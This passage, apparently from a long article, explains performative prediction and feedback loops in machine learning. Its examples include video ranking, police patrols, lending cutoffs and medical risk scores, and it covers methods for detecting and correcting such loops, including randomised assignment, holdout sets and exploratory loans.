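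Suppose a website predicts how many minutes people will watch a video, relative to the site's average. With a = 0.2, b = 0.9 and no penalty, a model that starts by predicting 0 for a video with a stable signal of 10 then predicts 2, 3.8 and 5.4. The prediction settles at 20 minutes, or 2 f*, of which 18 come from its own influence and 2 from quality. The gap to that final value shrinks by 10% a round, so closing 90% of it takes 22 rounds. But the prediction for a video with a stable signal of 5 settles at 10 minutes, so the model still ranks the two correctly, even if it started with them in the wrong order.

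If b = 1.2, each round makes the error 20% larger and the predictions diverge. A penalty of d = 0.5 restores convergence, with the error shrinking by 20% a round. However, the prediction for the first video settles at about 6.7 minutes above average, or 0.67 f*, when viewers will actually watch it for 10 minutes above average. The penalised model ranks videos correctly, but its forecasts are permanently a third too low.

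When b = 1.2, the only model whose forecasts match its own data predicts −f*, which means it predicts that people will watch the better video for 10 minutes less than average. Its influence makes this come true (0.2 × 10 − 1.2 × 10 = −10). The site would promote its worst videos even though its forecasts were perfectly accurate. Ordinary retraining moves away from this stable point unless it starts exactly there.

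A site that needs only a ranking can avoid the penalty by rescaling all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the predictions then approach the pattern of the stable signal for any positive b, unless they start as its exact opposite. They converge more slowly when the model has more influence.

### Forgetting the start without getting the right answer

A model can lose all trace of where it started and still be badly wrong about what matters. Suppose lectures and music videos have the same stable part, a f* = 0.2, but promotion works better for music. If b is 0.5 for lectures and 0.8 for music, and there is no penalty, the predictions end at

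- 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4 for lectures
- 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1.0 for music

This happens from every starting point. A music video with a stable part of 0.1, half that of the better lecture, would end at 0.5 and outrank it. Hardt notes that when b varies, the end point need not be proportional to the stable signal. So the article's closing claim, that the ranking by stable signal survives retraining, holds only if b is roughly equal across the items compared. That seems doubtful on a real platform, where a prominent slot probably helps a three-minute song more than an hour-long lecture.

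The forecasts for lectures and music are both accurate, but reading them as measurements of quality is a mistake that more data from the same site would not reveal.

The stable signal can also be unfair, because it includes everything in the outcome that the model doesn't affect, such as differences between districts in how often victims report crime.

### Why police patrols can still run away

Hardt's result differs from that of the urn model, in which patrols never find the correct split between two districts, because the two models learn from different quantities. Hardt's model learns the average outcome for each kind of case. If the website shows lectures to a tenth as many people, it gets fewer records about lectures, but that doesn't by itself lower the average time people spend watching them. The urn model learns from raw counts, which do fall when officers visit less often.

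In Hardt's notation, an urn for two districts with equal crime has a = 0 and b = 1, so the split has no tendency to move towards the true 50/50. Residents' reports add a signal that doesn't depend on where patrols go. Suppose 60% of patrols go to A, and residents of each district report crime at the same rate as an officer there would find it. A's share of the new entries is then (0.6 + 1)/3, or 53.3%. A department that set patrols from the latest entries alone would reduce the gap from an even split by two thirds each round.

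The lender does learn from averages, but Hardt also assumes that deployment may change how often each kind of case appears without ever removing a kind completely. Both examples break this assumption, because the lender stops lending to carpenters altogether and the cancer centre stops giving radiotherapy to people with fast-growing tumours.

Observing each kind of case occasionally may not be enough in practice, because Hardt's main results assume unlimited data in each round. A lender that makes one loan a year to a carpenter keeps carpenters in its data, but it would need decades to tell an 88% repayment rate from a 94% one.

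### The conditions compared

The table applies these conditions to the loops in earlier sections. "Outside signal" means evidence that the model does not influence.

| Loop | Observation of all cases | Outside signal | Strength of response | Memory | Form of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols based on crimes that officers find | Uneven, and none where patrols stop | Residents' reports | Full: finds follow patrols | Long files preserve the old split | Path dependence if crime is equal; self-confirming error if it differs |
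| Loans above a cutoff | None for refused applicants | Another lender's records, or loans at random | Irrelevant: refusal alone hides the outcome | Old pessimistic estimates persist | Self-confirming error |
| Treatment guided by a prognosis | Only under the treatment given | Randomised trials | Depends on doctors' trust and the treatment's effect | Altered outcomes stay in the records | Self-confirming error |
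| Interest rates based on risk | Only at the rate charged | Rates varied at random | Depends on how far higher rates cause default | The first rate can decide the last | Path dependence and self-confirming error |
| Songs ranked by past plays | Little or none for low-ranked songs | Plays after random display | Strong if listeners follow the ranking | Old plays protect early leaders | Path dependence |
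| A chatbot and its users | Users keep gathering evidence | Fact-checking from other sources | Locks in above a threshold of mutual trust | Early evidence counts again and again | Path dependence |
| Delegation to an AI | Practice ends with full delegation | Work done without the AI | Depends on the AI's skill and how fast human skill decays | Lost skill carries over | Path dependence |
| Models trained on model output | Rare cases disappear | Fresh human data | Grows with the synthetic share | Accumulation limits drift but keeps early bias | Path dependence |
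| Stored embeddings | Complete if the originals survive | The original files | None needed | The archive itself | Switching cost |

On its own, the strength of the response is a poor guide to whether a loop corrects itself. The lender can lock in an error about carpenters even if its decisions have no effect on anyone's ability to repay. The video site can recover the right ranking even when the model causes 90% of the outcome. Whether an error can correct itself depends more on continued observation and an outside signal. The strength of the response affects how quickly the correction happens and how far the end point is from the outside signal.

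Memory stabilizes the navigation app, but it also preserves an old split in the urn. Hardt's formulas for language models show how large the second effect can be. Suppose people write a tenth of each round's new text, and the latest model writes the rest. If developers train only on the latest round, half of the initial bias is gone after seven rounds. If they also keep all the old text, and the original collection was the size of one round's additions, losing half the bias takes about 1,500 rounds.

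The basic theory also assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note. In reality, a borrower with a damaged credit score or a radiologist who has lost a skill still has that problem when a new model is deployed. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to responses that depend on the entire history, but they then guarantee only that no fixed model would have done better on the data that occurred, even though a different model might have led to a better history.

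### Whether stability is the right goal

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that retraining can converge to the worst possible model. The paper's example is abstract, but the same equations could describe a bus company. Let θ be the share of a full timetable that the company runs. Demand depends on how often the buses run and equals 0.8θ. The company earns θ times demand and pays running costs of θ²/2.

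With a full timetable, the company earns 0.8, pays 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.3. But if it treats last year's demand of 0.8 as fixed, the most profitable plan is to run 80% of the timetable. Demand then falls to 0.64, so the company cuts again. Although each cut is the best response to accurate data, the company eventually reaches a stable point where it runs no buses and makes no profit, the least profitable outcome available.

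This example meets every condition of the convergence theorem, with a ratio of 0.8. Miller and colleagues show that in this family of problems, stable and optimal points coincide when the ratio is below 0.5, while between 0.5 and 1 retraining converges reliably to the worst point. Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models always lie within a certain distance of each other if the loss is well behaved. But for the bus company that distance is 1.6, and the timetable only ranges from 0 to 1, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any timetable.

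Accurate forecasts are no safeguard either. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) constructs a case where the actual probability is always one percentage point closer to the middle than the forecast. If a school whose forecasts had this effect told every student that they had about a 50% chance of graduating, about half would graduate. The forecasts would be almost perfectly calibrated, but their average squared error would be 0.25, the highest that any constant forecast could produce. Forecasting 0% for everyone would lead 1% to graduate, and forecasting 100% would lead 99% to graduate, so either forecast would have an average squared error of only 0.01.

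In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) describe a related problem, using the example of a house-price model that learns from sales for which it recommended prices. They derive conditions under which such a system's errors shrink to zero or spread without limit. Shrinking errors would not show that the model had learned anything about houses, since they would also occur if buyers simply paid the recommended price.

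Miller and colleagues conclude that developers should minimise performative risk directly, by anticipating how people will respond. This isn't enough in the school example, where the two optimal forecasts have the same performative risk even though almost everyone graduates under one and almost nobody under the other. The choice between them depends on what the school wants for its students, which forecasting error doesn't measure.

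An optimiser also has an incentive to make people more predictable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) suggests that an AI system that merely retrains to a stable point could be safer, because the point it reaches depends on its starting point and other accidents rather than on a goal. This is an advantage over deliberate steering, but the system could still settle at a harmful point by chance.

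*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) argues that aiming only for accuracy is not neutral and can harm the people whose behaviour a model predicts. Fybish and Susnjak describe Khosrowi's two responses to this problem. On the "appraisal" view, a model's good effects count in its favour, so a pandemic forecast that frightens people into staying at home may be a success even though fewer die than it predicted. On the "mitigation" view, forecasters should allow for people's reactions to the forecast and still try to be accurate. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first may let values shape forecasts in ways that make them less credible, and the second may give up the benefits of influencing people.

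De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, reject the search for a stable point. Drawing on fifteen years of applied work in government and public policy, they argue that the purpose of such models is to influence the world, and that institutions should manage that influence continuously. An early-warning system for police misconduct, for example, is supposed to change how supervisors and officers behave. They would judge a model by whether it improves on what the organisation did before, and would let the people affected decide what counts as an improvement.

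Comparing results with past practice is a better test than stability for the bus company, whose managers would notice that they were carrying fewer passengers than before. It helps the lender less, because the lender would see a healthy repayment rate and have no record of the carpenters it should have approved. The comparison also gets harder after years of deployment, because nobody knows how the old practice would perform on today's cases. De Unánue and Sobrino support their position with cases and philosophical argument, and don't test it against a policy of retraining until the model is stable. But they are right that convergence is a poor reason to stop checking, since operators see no new sign of an error once a loop has locked it in.

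## How to tell feedback from real change

Suppose a police department starts using a prediction model, and a year later one district has 50% more recorded drug offences. Drug dealing there may have increased for reasons unrelated to the police. Officers may be spending more time in the district and finding a larger share of the same offences. Or the patrols may have changed how people behave. A lender that sees more defaults, or a website that sees more clicks, also has to distinguish between these kinds of explanation.

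A reinforcing loop can make a model's forecasts accurate, as in the house-price example from Veprikov and colleagues, so accuracy on new data doesn't show whether the model is tracking real change or its own effects. Standard monitoring software raises an alarm when incoming data change, but it can't separate changes the model caused from any others, as Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*. An ageing population, which Fybish and Susnjak give as an example of outside change, could set off the same alarm as a successful readmission model. Real shifts rarely have only one kind of cause, as Lee and Zrnic (2026) add in *Partially Performative Prediction*, so the useful question is how much of a change the model caused.

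### Assigning predictions at random

A lender can't measure the effect of its predictions by comparing customers it rated safe with customers it rated risky, since the two groups would have differed anyway. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose assigning predictions at random while collecting data, before anyone trains a model. If customers randomly labeled safe then have different outcomes from those randomly labeled risky, beyond what chance would explain, the predictions affected the outcomes.

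They also estimate how many cases each group needs:

N = 3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the outcome under the two predictions, and 3.84 is the usual cutoff for statistical significance. For the taxi drivers who default 8% of the time at low interest rates and 20% at high ones, N is about 64. If the default rates were 8% and 9%, N would be nearly 6,000. With these sample sizes, the test would still miss the effect about half the time, because the formula puts the expected result exactly at the cutoff. An 80% chance of finding the effect requires roughly twice as many cases.

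Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset built to study such effects, so they used one from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion site that had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's data but not in the women's, and the effect was so small that it showed up in only 52% of samples of 100,000.

A null result can hide effects that cancel out. If a warning helps half of the people who get it and harms the other half equally, the average outcome doesn't change. Experiments can also be impractical, because mortgage outcomes take years to arrive and a hospital can't tell doctors at random that a patient will die.

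Comparing outcomes would also miss a prediction that changes who turns up. A 2024 method by Gower-Winter and colleagues tests for this by dividing cases into groups by some feature, giving neighbouring groups opposite predictions, and swapping the predictions after a set period. If a kind of case becomes more common after receiving a particular prediction, that suggests a loop. The method detected simulated loops well, though weak ones needed longer trials. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, despite a significance threshold of 1%. During the trial, the predictions ignore almost everything known about each person, which might be acceptable for adverts but not for loans.

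### Withholding the model's output

A holdout set is a randomly chosen group for whom nobody uses the model's output. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin. Women in the holdout set would get ordinary care without a score.

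Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show what a holdout set could reveal, using the example of a patient whose risk of a blood clot is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the predicted risk, retraining may settle on a score of 30%, which prompts just enough treatment to make the real risk 30%. The hospital's records would then match the score. If similar patients in a holdout set went untreated, their risk would be 50%, and the hospital could see that acting on the score had lowered the risk by 20 percentage points. Patients who were scored but not treated can't replace the holdout set, because doctors probably left many of them untreated due to their low scores.

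A small holdout set gives noisy estimates, while a large one denies more patients the benefit of the score. Under simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total harm from both problems need only grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the population. Eight times as many patients would then mean about four times the harm. The researchers argue that using a holdout set is often more ethical than giving everyone a less accurate score, because it confines the harm to a small group. That argument is easier to accept for a score with modest benefits than for one that prevents many deaths. Doctors who have used a score for years may also have learned which patients it flags, and the holdout set would then no longer show what care was like before the model.

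In an experiment on a recommender platform, shared training data can contaminate the comparison group. Suppose a new algorithm promotes recent videos to half of the users, who watch for 60 minutes a day. The other half keep the old algorithm and would watch for 50 minutes if it trained only on their own clicks. But it also trains on the first group's clicks and learns which recent videos are good, so they watch for 54 minutes. The experiment then shows a gain of 6 minutes when the real gain is 10.

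Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this bias in a test where a global recommender promoted recent content in some countries but not in others. Among the countries without the promotion, those whose viewing overlapped more with the countries that had it watched a greater amount of recent content. This is a correlation across countries, and Brennan and colleagues don't present it as rigorous proof.

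Training each algorithm only on its own group's data keeps the two separate but leaves both with less data. This may hurt one more than the other, which creates a new bias. Assigning whole countries or clusters of similar users to one algorithm reduces the influence of each algorithm's data on the other if the clusters have little in common. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes complete separation as often infeasible.

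Even a tiny experiment can start the feedback loop it is meant to measure. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports on a campaign that altered at most one in 400 recommendations on a video platform. Total use rose by about 2% that week, and night-time use by nearly 15%. The recommender had adapted to the intervention, so these figures include feedback as well as the direct effect.

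### Changing the order of results

Performative power measures how much a firm can change people's behaviour through its algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

P = the maximum, over actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is person u's current data, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f. Because P is a maximum, the measured effect of any single available action is a lower bound on P. For example, Hardt and colleagues use an earlier estimate that a better position for a search advert adds 0.0048 clicks per display, a 21% increase over the baseline.

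Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how a search result's position affects its clicks, without help from the search companies. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged the page for each search before the user saw it. Over five months, 85 participants made about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google. Moving the top result down one place cut its click rate from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On pages with shopping boxes, the combination of adverts, boxes and a one-place demotion reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

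Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks, so a search engine that learned from raw clicks would have found support for every order tested. But Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results did there, so the clicks also contained some information about relevance. Randomly reordering the results showed both effects.

The experiment assumes that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect how people behave in later ones. It measures immediate clicks, not what happens after the search engine retrains on them or after users' habits change. The researchers had also recruited the participants personally, though the European Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK when a result moved down two places.

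Without randomisation, researchers can easily overestimate the effect of rank. *CITECHOICE* (2026) studied AI agents that search for documents and cite some of them. The citation rate was 42.3 percentage points lower at rank five than at rank one. Yet moving a document above a competitor raised its citation rate by only 7.9 points, and a separate check on 56 pairs found no effect. These figures come from different sets of documents and aren't strictly comparable, but much of the original gap may exist because better documents ranked higher.

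### Measurements from outside the loop

A survey can show whether an outcome changed or only how often it was recorded. Suppose recorded burglaries in a city rise from 600 to 900, while a survey of victims estimates 2,000 burglaries in both years. Burglary has stayed the same, but the share recorded has risen from 30% to 45%. If the survey's estimate had risen to 3,000, the increase would be real. The model could still have caused it, for instance by directing patrols away from the streets where burglars work, but the survey alone couldn't show that.

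Surveys are also too small for most local questions. If burglars break into 2% of households a year, a sample of 10,000 households contains about 200 victims, enough for a decent citywide estimate. A district with 300 respondents has about six victims, and chance could easily make that three or nine.

The outside source must also be independent. Another lender's repayment records are less useful if both lenders rely on the same credit score, because both will have refused many of the same people. People can report what happened to them more reliably than why they did something. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes an experiment in which 585 people read a Reddit feed. A post's rank influenced which posts they chose, but they rarely gave rank as a reason.

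### Comparing three successive models

Hardt shows that a developer can solve the retraining formula from the previous section for the strength of feedback, using the predictions of three consecutive models. For a single video, the developer divides the second change in the prediction by the first, then multiplies the result by 1 + d, where d is the penalty used in training.

In the earlier example without a penalty, the predicted watch times were 0, 2 and 3.8 minutes above average. The changes are 2 and 1.8, so the feedback strength b is 1.8/2 = 0.9. The stable part of the outcome is the second prediction minus b times the first, or 2 − 0.9 × 0 = 2. Retraining will therefore settle at 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 minutes above average, which the developer can calculate after two updates instead of waiting for dozens. To estimate b from many videos at once, Hardt multiplies each video's two changes together,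 adds up the products and divides by the sum of the squared first changes.

This method needs only saved models, not an experiment, but it assumes that nothing except the model is changing. Suppose the model has no influence, and a fad raises viewers' real interest from 0 to 2 and then to 3.8. The three models make the same predictions as before, so the developer again calculates a feedback strength of 0.9. If there is real feedback of 0.9 but the stable part also rises from 2 to 2.5 between updates, the third prediction is 4.3. The estimate becomes 2.3/2 = 1.15, which wrongly implies that repeated retraining will make the predictions grow without limit. Hardt acknowledges that when the environment drifts, successive changes don't isolate the feedback unless something more is known about the drift.

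Noise is another difficulty. Once retraining has nearly settled, the changes between models are tiny, and sampling error can swamp them.

Running two models at the same time on randomly assigned groups of users would separate feedback from drift. If one model predicts 10 minutes for a video and the other 12, and the average watch times are 11 and 12.8, the feedback strength is the ratio of the differences, 1.8/2 = 0.9. A fad would raise both watch times by the same amount and leave the difference between them unchanged, provided the two groups don't influence each other.

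### Forecasts for each possible action

A conditional forecast predicts the outcome under each action people might take in response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates its advantage with Covid-19. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and a large outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. Any single forecast is then wrong, but a forecaster can correctly predict a large outbreak without distancing and a small one with it.

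The same approach can help a lender interpret a rise in defaults. Suppose the lender has forecast that 14% of florists will default at 10% interest and 20% will default at 20% interest. If it raises the rate from 10% to 20% and defaults go from 14% to 20%, its own decision explains the rise. If defaults reach 25%, the other five percentage points have another cause, or the forecast was wrong.

This works only if the forecast affects the outcome through the action alone and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. The Covid-19 forecast fails the first condition if people read it and stay at home without an official order. The lender's forecast fails the second if loan officers charge more to florists who seem unreliable in person.

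A conditional forecaster can also cheat, because nobody observes what would have happened under the action not taken. Suppose policy X carries a 50% risk of disaster and policy Y a 90% risk, and the government picks whichever has the lower forecast risk. If the forecaster reports both risks honestly, the government chooses X, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely puts the risk of X at 95%, the government chooses Y, the more dangerous policy, and the expected error is only 0.09 because the forecast for Y is correct.

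Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't reliably reward correct forecasts in such settings, even when the conditions above hold. One of their solutions bases the forecaster's score partly on how well the decision turns out.

### Simulating the loop before deployment

Developers can also look for loops before a model affects anyone. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates a system under many combinations of design choices and assumptions about how people respond. It repeats each simulation until the average result is stable, then uses regression to find which choices and assumptions most affect fairness over time.

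In one policing example, the average gap in policing levels between districts grew from 0.7% to 21.5%. The share of crimes discovered outside the predicted hotspots explained 69% of the variation between simulations, while the share discovered inside them explained only about 5%. In an example with opioid risk scores, the choice between two types of model explained 97% of the variation, so uncertainty about how patients would behave had little effect.

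These percentages depend on the ranges the researchers allowed. They assumed that police discover 80% to 100% of crimes in hotspots and 20% to 50% elsewhere. They also generated the crimes in advance, so patrols could change which ones the police discovered but couldn't deter any. Researchers can't find a feedback loop that they left out of their simulation. They want to identify what developers should measure, and don't claim to forecast what will happen in a particular city. The policing result suggests that a department should find out how much crime it misses outside its hotspots.

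### What a monitoring report needs

For an outsider to judge whether a feedback loop is present, a monitoring report would have to contain:

- each case's prediction, the version of the model that made it, whether anyone saw it and what they did next
- the outcome, or the reason it is missing
- the probability that the case could have received a different decision, including any random assignment
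- results for a comparison group that the model didn't influence, and an account of whose data trained the system used on that group
- predictions by several successive models for the same fixed set of cases, with the dates of other changes, such as new recording rules or software faults
- a measurement of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model's decisions

Deployers can easily keep the predictions and old models, but they often lack the outcomes. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that outcomes are frequently absent or late, so companies track shifts in the input data instead. Those shifts don't show how the model is affected. According to Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, a hospital's records may not even show that a high score led to treatment. A lender with a fixed cutoff has no comparison group.

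Researchers can sometimes create the missing evidence themselves, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did with their browser extension. That works for a public website because users can install software that changes what they see. Outsiders cannot randomise a bank's or hospital's decisions, so the evidence will exist only if the institution chooses to collect it or someone requires it to.

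## Correcting a model after it has shaped its data

Suppose a lender begins to suspect that its model has been wrong for three years. Before the model was launched, loan officers had lent to 50 carpenters and 6 of them defaulted, so the model estimated a carpenter's chance of repaying at 88%. That is below the lender's break-even point of 91%, so the lender has refused every carpenter since, although their true chance of repaying is 94%. Carpenters make up 5,000 of the 100,000 applicants it refuses each year.

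The model also sets interest rates on the lender's car loans. As in the earlier example, it charges taxi drivers 25% interest, and 20% of them default. Only 8% would default if the rate were 10%.

### Why retraining and rollback fall short

Engineers usually repair an outdated model by retraining it on recent data, which works when the world has changed since the model was trained. But the lender's recent data contain no carpenters, and the only taxi drivers in them paid 25%. If the lender corrects the carpenters' score by hand but retrains the model before any new carpenters have repaid, the model learns from the same 50 old loans and the score returns to 88%. If the lender drops those loans, the model has to extrapolate from other trades, and the lender has no records to check the result against. Penalties that weaken feedback during training don't help either, because they add no outcomes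 to the data.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves that retraining can fail to correct an overly strict lending rule. Suppose a lender starts with a cutoff stricter than the best one, and its learning method changes the rule only to fix mistakes on its own records. If the model makes no mistakes on the people it approved, retraining never reaches the best cutoff. In the paper's simulation using US credit scores, a lender that started with a cutoff of 650 or higher learned a nearly useless model, however much data it collected.

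Rollback, which means restoring an earlier version of the model, is a good response to a bad release that has been running for a week. After three years, the earlier model receives applications from people whom the later one has affected. For example, a refused applicant may try several other lenders, each of which makes a credit inquiry that lowers the applicant's score. Say a carpenter had a score of 690 and the old system approved anyone above 685. After two refusals and four inquiries, the score is 675, and the old system refuses someone it would once have approved. Other carpenters have stopped applying. The launch version was also wrong about carpenters, so the lender would have to go back to using loan officers, whom it may no longer employ.

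### Lending to a few refused applicants

A lender can learn directly whether applicants it would otherwise refuse will repay by approving some of them at random, which researchers call exploration. If it would otherwise refuse 100,000 people in a year and approves 2% of them, it gets 2,000 outcomes. If 10% of those borrowers default, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/2,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so the lender learns the group's overall default rate quite precisely.

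The lender learns much less about carpenters, because only about 100 of the 2,000 loans go to them. The standard error for that group is 2.4 points, too large to tell 94% from 91% with confidence. The lender could run the test for several years or concentrate it on applicants for whom the decision is close.

Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing*, take the second approach. Their lender makes test loans only to refused applicants whose predicted repayment rate is above a floor, which it adjusts as its estimates improve. Suppose the floor is 85%, and 30,000 of the refused applicants have predicted rates between 85% and 91%. If all 2,000 test loans go to them, about 330 go to carpenters, and the standard error of the estimate for carpenters falls to 1.3 points. Yang and colleagues prove that the initial bias in the estimates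 disappears when scores have a single-peaked distribution. But the lender still learns nothing about a group below the floor. If the model had wrongly predicted an 80% repayment rate for carpenters, they would get no test loans until the floor dropped to that level.

The cost of the test depends on how many borrowers default, which the lender doesn't know. On loans of $10,000 at 10% interest, 1,800 repayments earn $1.8 million and 200 defaults lose $2 million, so the test costs $200,000. Lending to 5,000 carpenters a year would earn about $1.7 million, so in this example the test is well worth its cost.

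Real refused applicants can be far riskier. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, an online lender that approved 1,967 applications in Spain at random. Of those borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the customers Monedo had accepted normally. If 66% of this lender's test loans failed completely, it would lose about $12.5 million.

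Testing a model with a $1,000 loan puts a tenth as much money at risk as testing it with a $10,000 loan, but someone who repays the smaller loan may still default on the larger one. Yang and colleagues find that lenders correct a model more slowly with these small trial loans than with full-sized ones, though the trial loans can cost less overall.

The lender can run the test on taxi drivers at almost no cost by offering 10% interest to a few hundred of them chosen at random. If 8% of them default, it makes a small profit on those loans, whereas it only breaks even on loans at 25%.

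### The ethics of lending by lottery

Kilbertus and colleagues say that deciding everything at random would be unacceptable or unethical, since in criminal justice it would mean releasing defendants by coin flip. But a lender already knows what happens to the people it approves, so it can approve a random selection of the applicants it would have refused, while still approving everyone it would have approved anyway. Kilbertus and colleagues add that a fixed rule, such as approving every fiftieth applicant who would otherwise be refused, would also work as long as every kind of applicant has some chance of approval.

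A random loan can still hurt the person who gets it, and two experiments with real lenders measured the effects on borrowers. For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) worked with a South African lender that charged 200% annual interest, and had its computers prompt loan officers to approve randomly chosen applicants they had just turned down. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa* gives the sample as 787 applicants, all of whom officers considered close to creditworthy. Six to twelve months later, the applicants selected for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry, but they were also more stressed and depressed. The extra loans seem to have been profitable, though less so than ordinary ones.

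*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) studied a Nigerian phone-based lender that approved 4% of new applicants regardless of their credit scores. About three months later, well-being was 0.28 standard deviations higher among those approved automatically, mostly because they were less depressed. The researchers could rule out large increases or decreases in income and spending.

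These results make it hard to argue that lending to refused applicants is usually harmful. But both experiments used small, short-term loans, so they don't show what happens to someone who defaults on $10,000. The lender could promise not to report defaults on test loans to credit agencies, but if borrowers knew this, some would have less reason to repay, and the test would no longer measure ordinary repayment.

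Consent is a separate problem. Karlan and Zinman's applicants weren't told that chance had played a part. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that social media and AI systems constantly experiment on people without the institutional checks that medicine developed after its scandals. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues raise similar concerns about systems that run such experiments autonomously. A lender can meet part of this objection by submitting its test to an outside ethics committee, as Björkegren and colleagues did. Their partner also frequently ran randomised tests as part of its normal business.

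Some philosophers think a lottery can be fairer than a ranking. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) starts from John Broome's theory that people can have claims to a good, and that a slightly stronger claim shouldn't leave someone with a weaker claim no chance of getting it. The paper proposes lotteries weighted by the strength of each claim. Critics reply that nobody can measure claims well enough to set the weights. Jain and colleagues answer that any way of allocating the good has the same difficulty, and that uncertainty is a reason not to refuse the same people every time.

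Their argument applies better to kidneys than to loans. The lender refuses people because it expects them to default, not because it has run out of money, and it isn't clear that people have a claim to a loan they can't repay. The point about repeated refusal does apply to loans. Jain and colleagues note that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring tools, so one model's mistake can shut a person out of many jobs. Similarly, when lenders share a credit score, one mistake can shut a carpenter out of many loans.

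### Reweighting the records that exist

The lender could also weight each existing record by the inverse of its chance of being observed, the correction described earlier for patrols and clicks. If loan officers used to approve half of all roofers and every baker, each roofer's record would count twice.

This can't help carpenters until the lender starts exploring, because the lender has no records of them since the launch. With 2% exploration, each test loan counts 50 times, so one unlucky default counts as 50. Kilbertus and colleagues warn that estimates become very noisy when the new rule would often approve people the old rule rarely approved.

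Reweighting helped little on Monedo's data. When a model trained in the ordinary way picked the safest 20% to 40% of applicants, 23.9% of them turned out to be bad risks. Reweighting reduced this to 23.5%. A method by Kozodoi and colleagues that guesses outcomes for a carefully selected set of refused applicants reduced it to 22.1%.

Using refused applicants to check a model gave much better results. Testing on accepted customers alone misjudged the model's AUC by about 0.12. Filling in likely outcomes for refused applicants, based on existing scores, cut the error to about 0.01. But this method would not help the carpenters, because the lender would fill in their outcomes using the same 88%.

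Reweighting also fails when the records omit the reasons for a decision. *JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) simulated a debt collector with a million loans, where unrecorded hardship affected both which borrowers the collector contacted and whether they paid. Several standard methods, including reweighting, gave similar estimates of the value of home visits, but all were about a fifth too low. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Estimates from randomised decisions avoided this error, but their margins of error were about three times as wide, so matching the precision of the other methods would take roughly nine times as many random decisions.

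Differences between loan officers can sometimes replace an experiment. If the lender assigns applications to officers more or less by chance, and some officers are more lenient, the loans they approve show whether borderline applicants repay. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) tests this approach on 10,459 home loan applications with artificially hidden outcomes, and reports that it was more accurate than reweighting by applicants' recorded features. The lender had this variation before the launch, but using a single model with a single cutoff eliminates it.

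Recommenders are easier to correct, since a company can log exactly why each item appeared. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) train a recommender to estimate how a user would rate an item if the system recommended it, adjusting for the system's earlier predictions. In simulations, this method gave better recommendations than previous corrections. It still requires every kind of item to have some chance of appearing.

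### Keeping old data and recording what the model touched

The lender's files from before the launch are its only records of how carpenters repay. If it had deleted them, it could not have discovered that the whole case against carpenters rested on six defaults. Similarly, Myakala and colleagues' filter for synthetic documents needs a reference sample of text from before generative AI, and nobody can collect more of that now. Old data do go stale, however, so fifty loans from another economic climate can justify running a test but can't replace it.

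Provenance records show where each entry came from and which model affected it. Kozodoi and colleagues explain why these records matter for reweighting a lender's data, which is valid only if the recorded features fully explain who got a loan. The lender can assume this across several generations of models if it has documented every past approval rule. The assumption can fail if staff followed even one undocumented practice, such as rejecting anyone with a court judgment, or if a feature that an earlier model used is no longer available, perhaps because of a new privacy rule.

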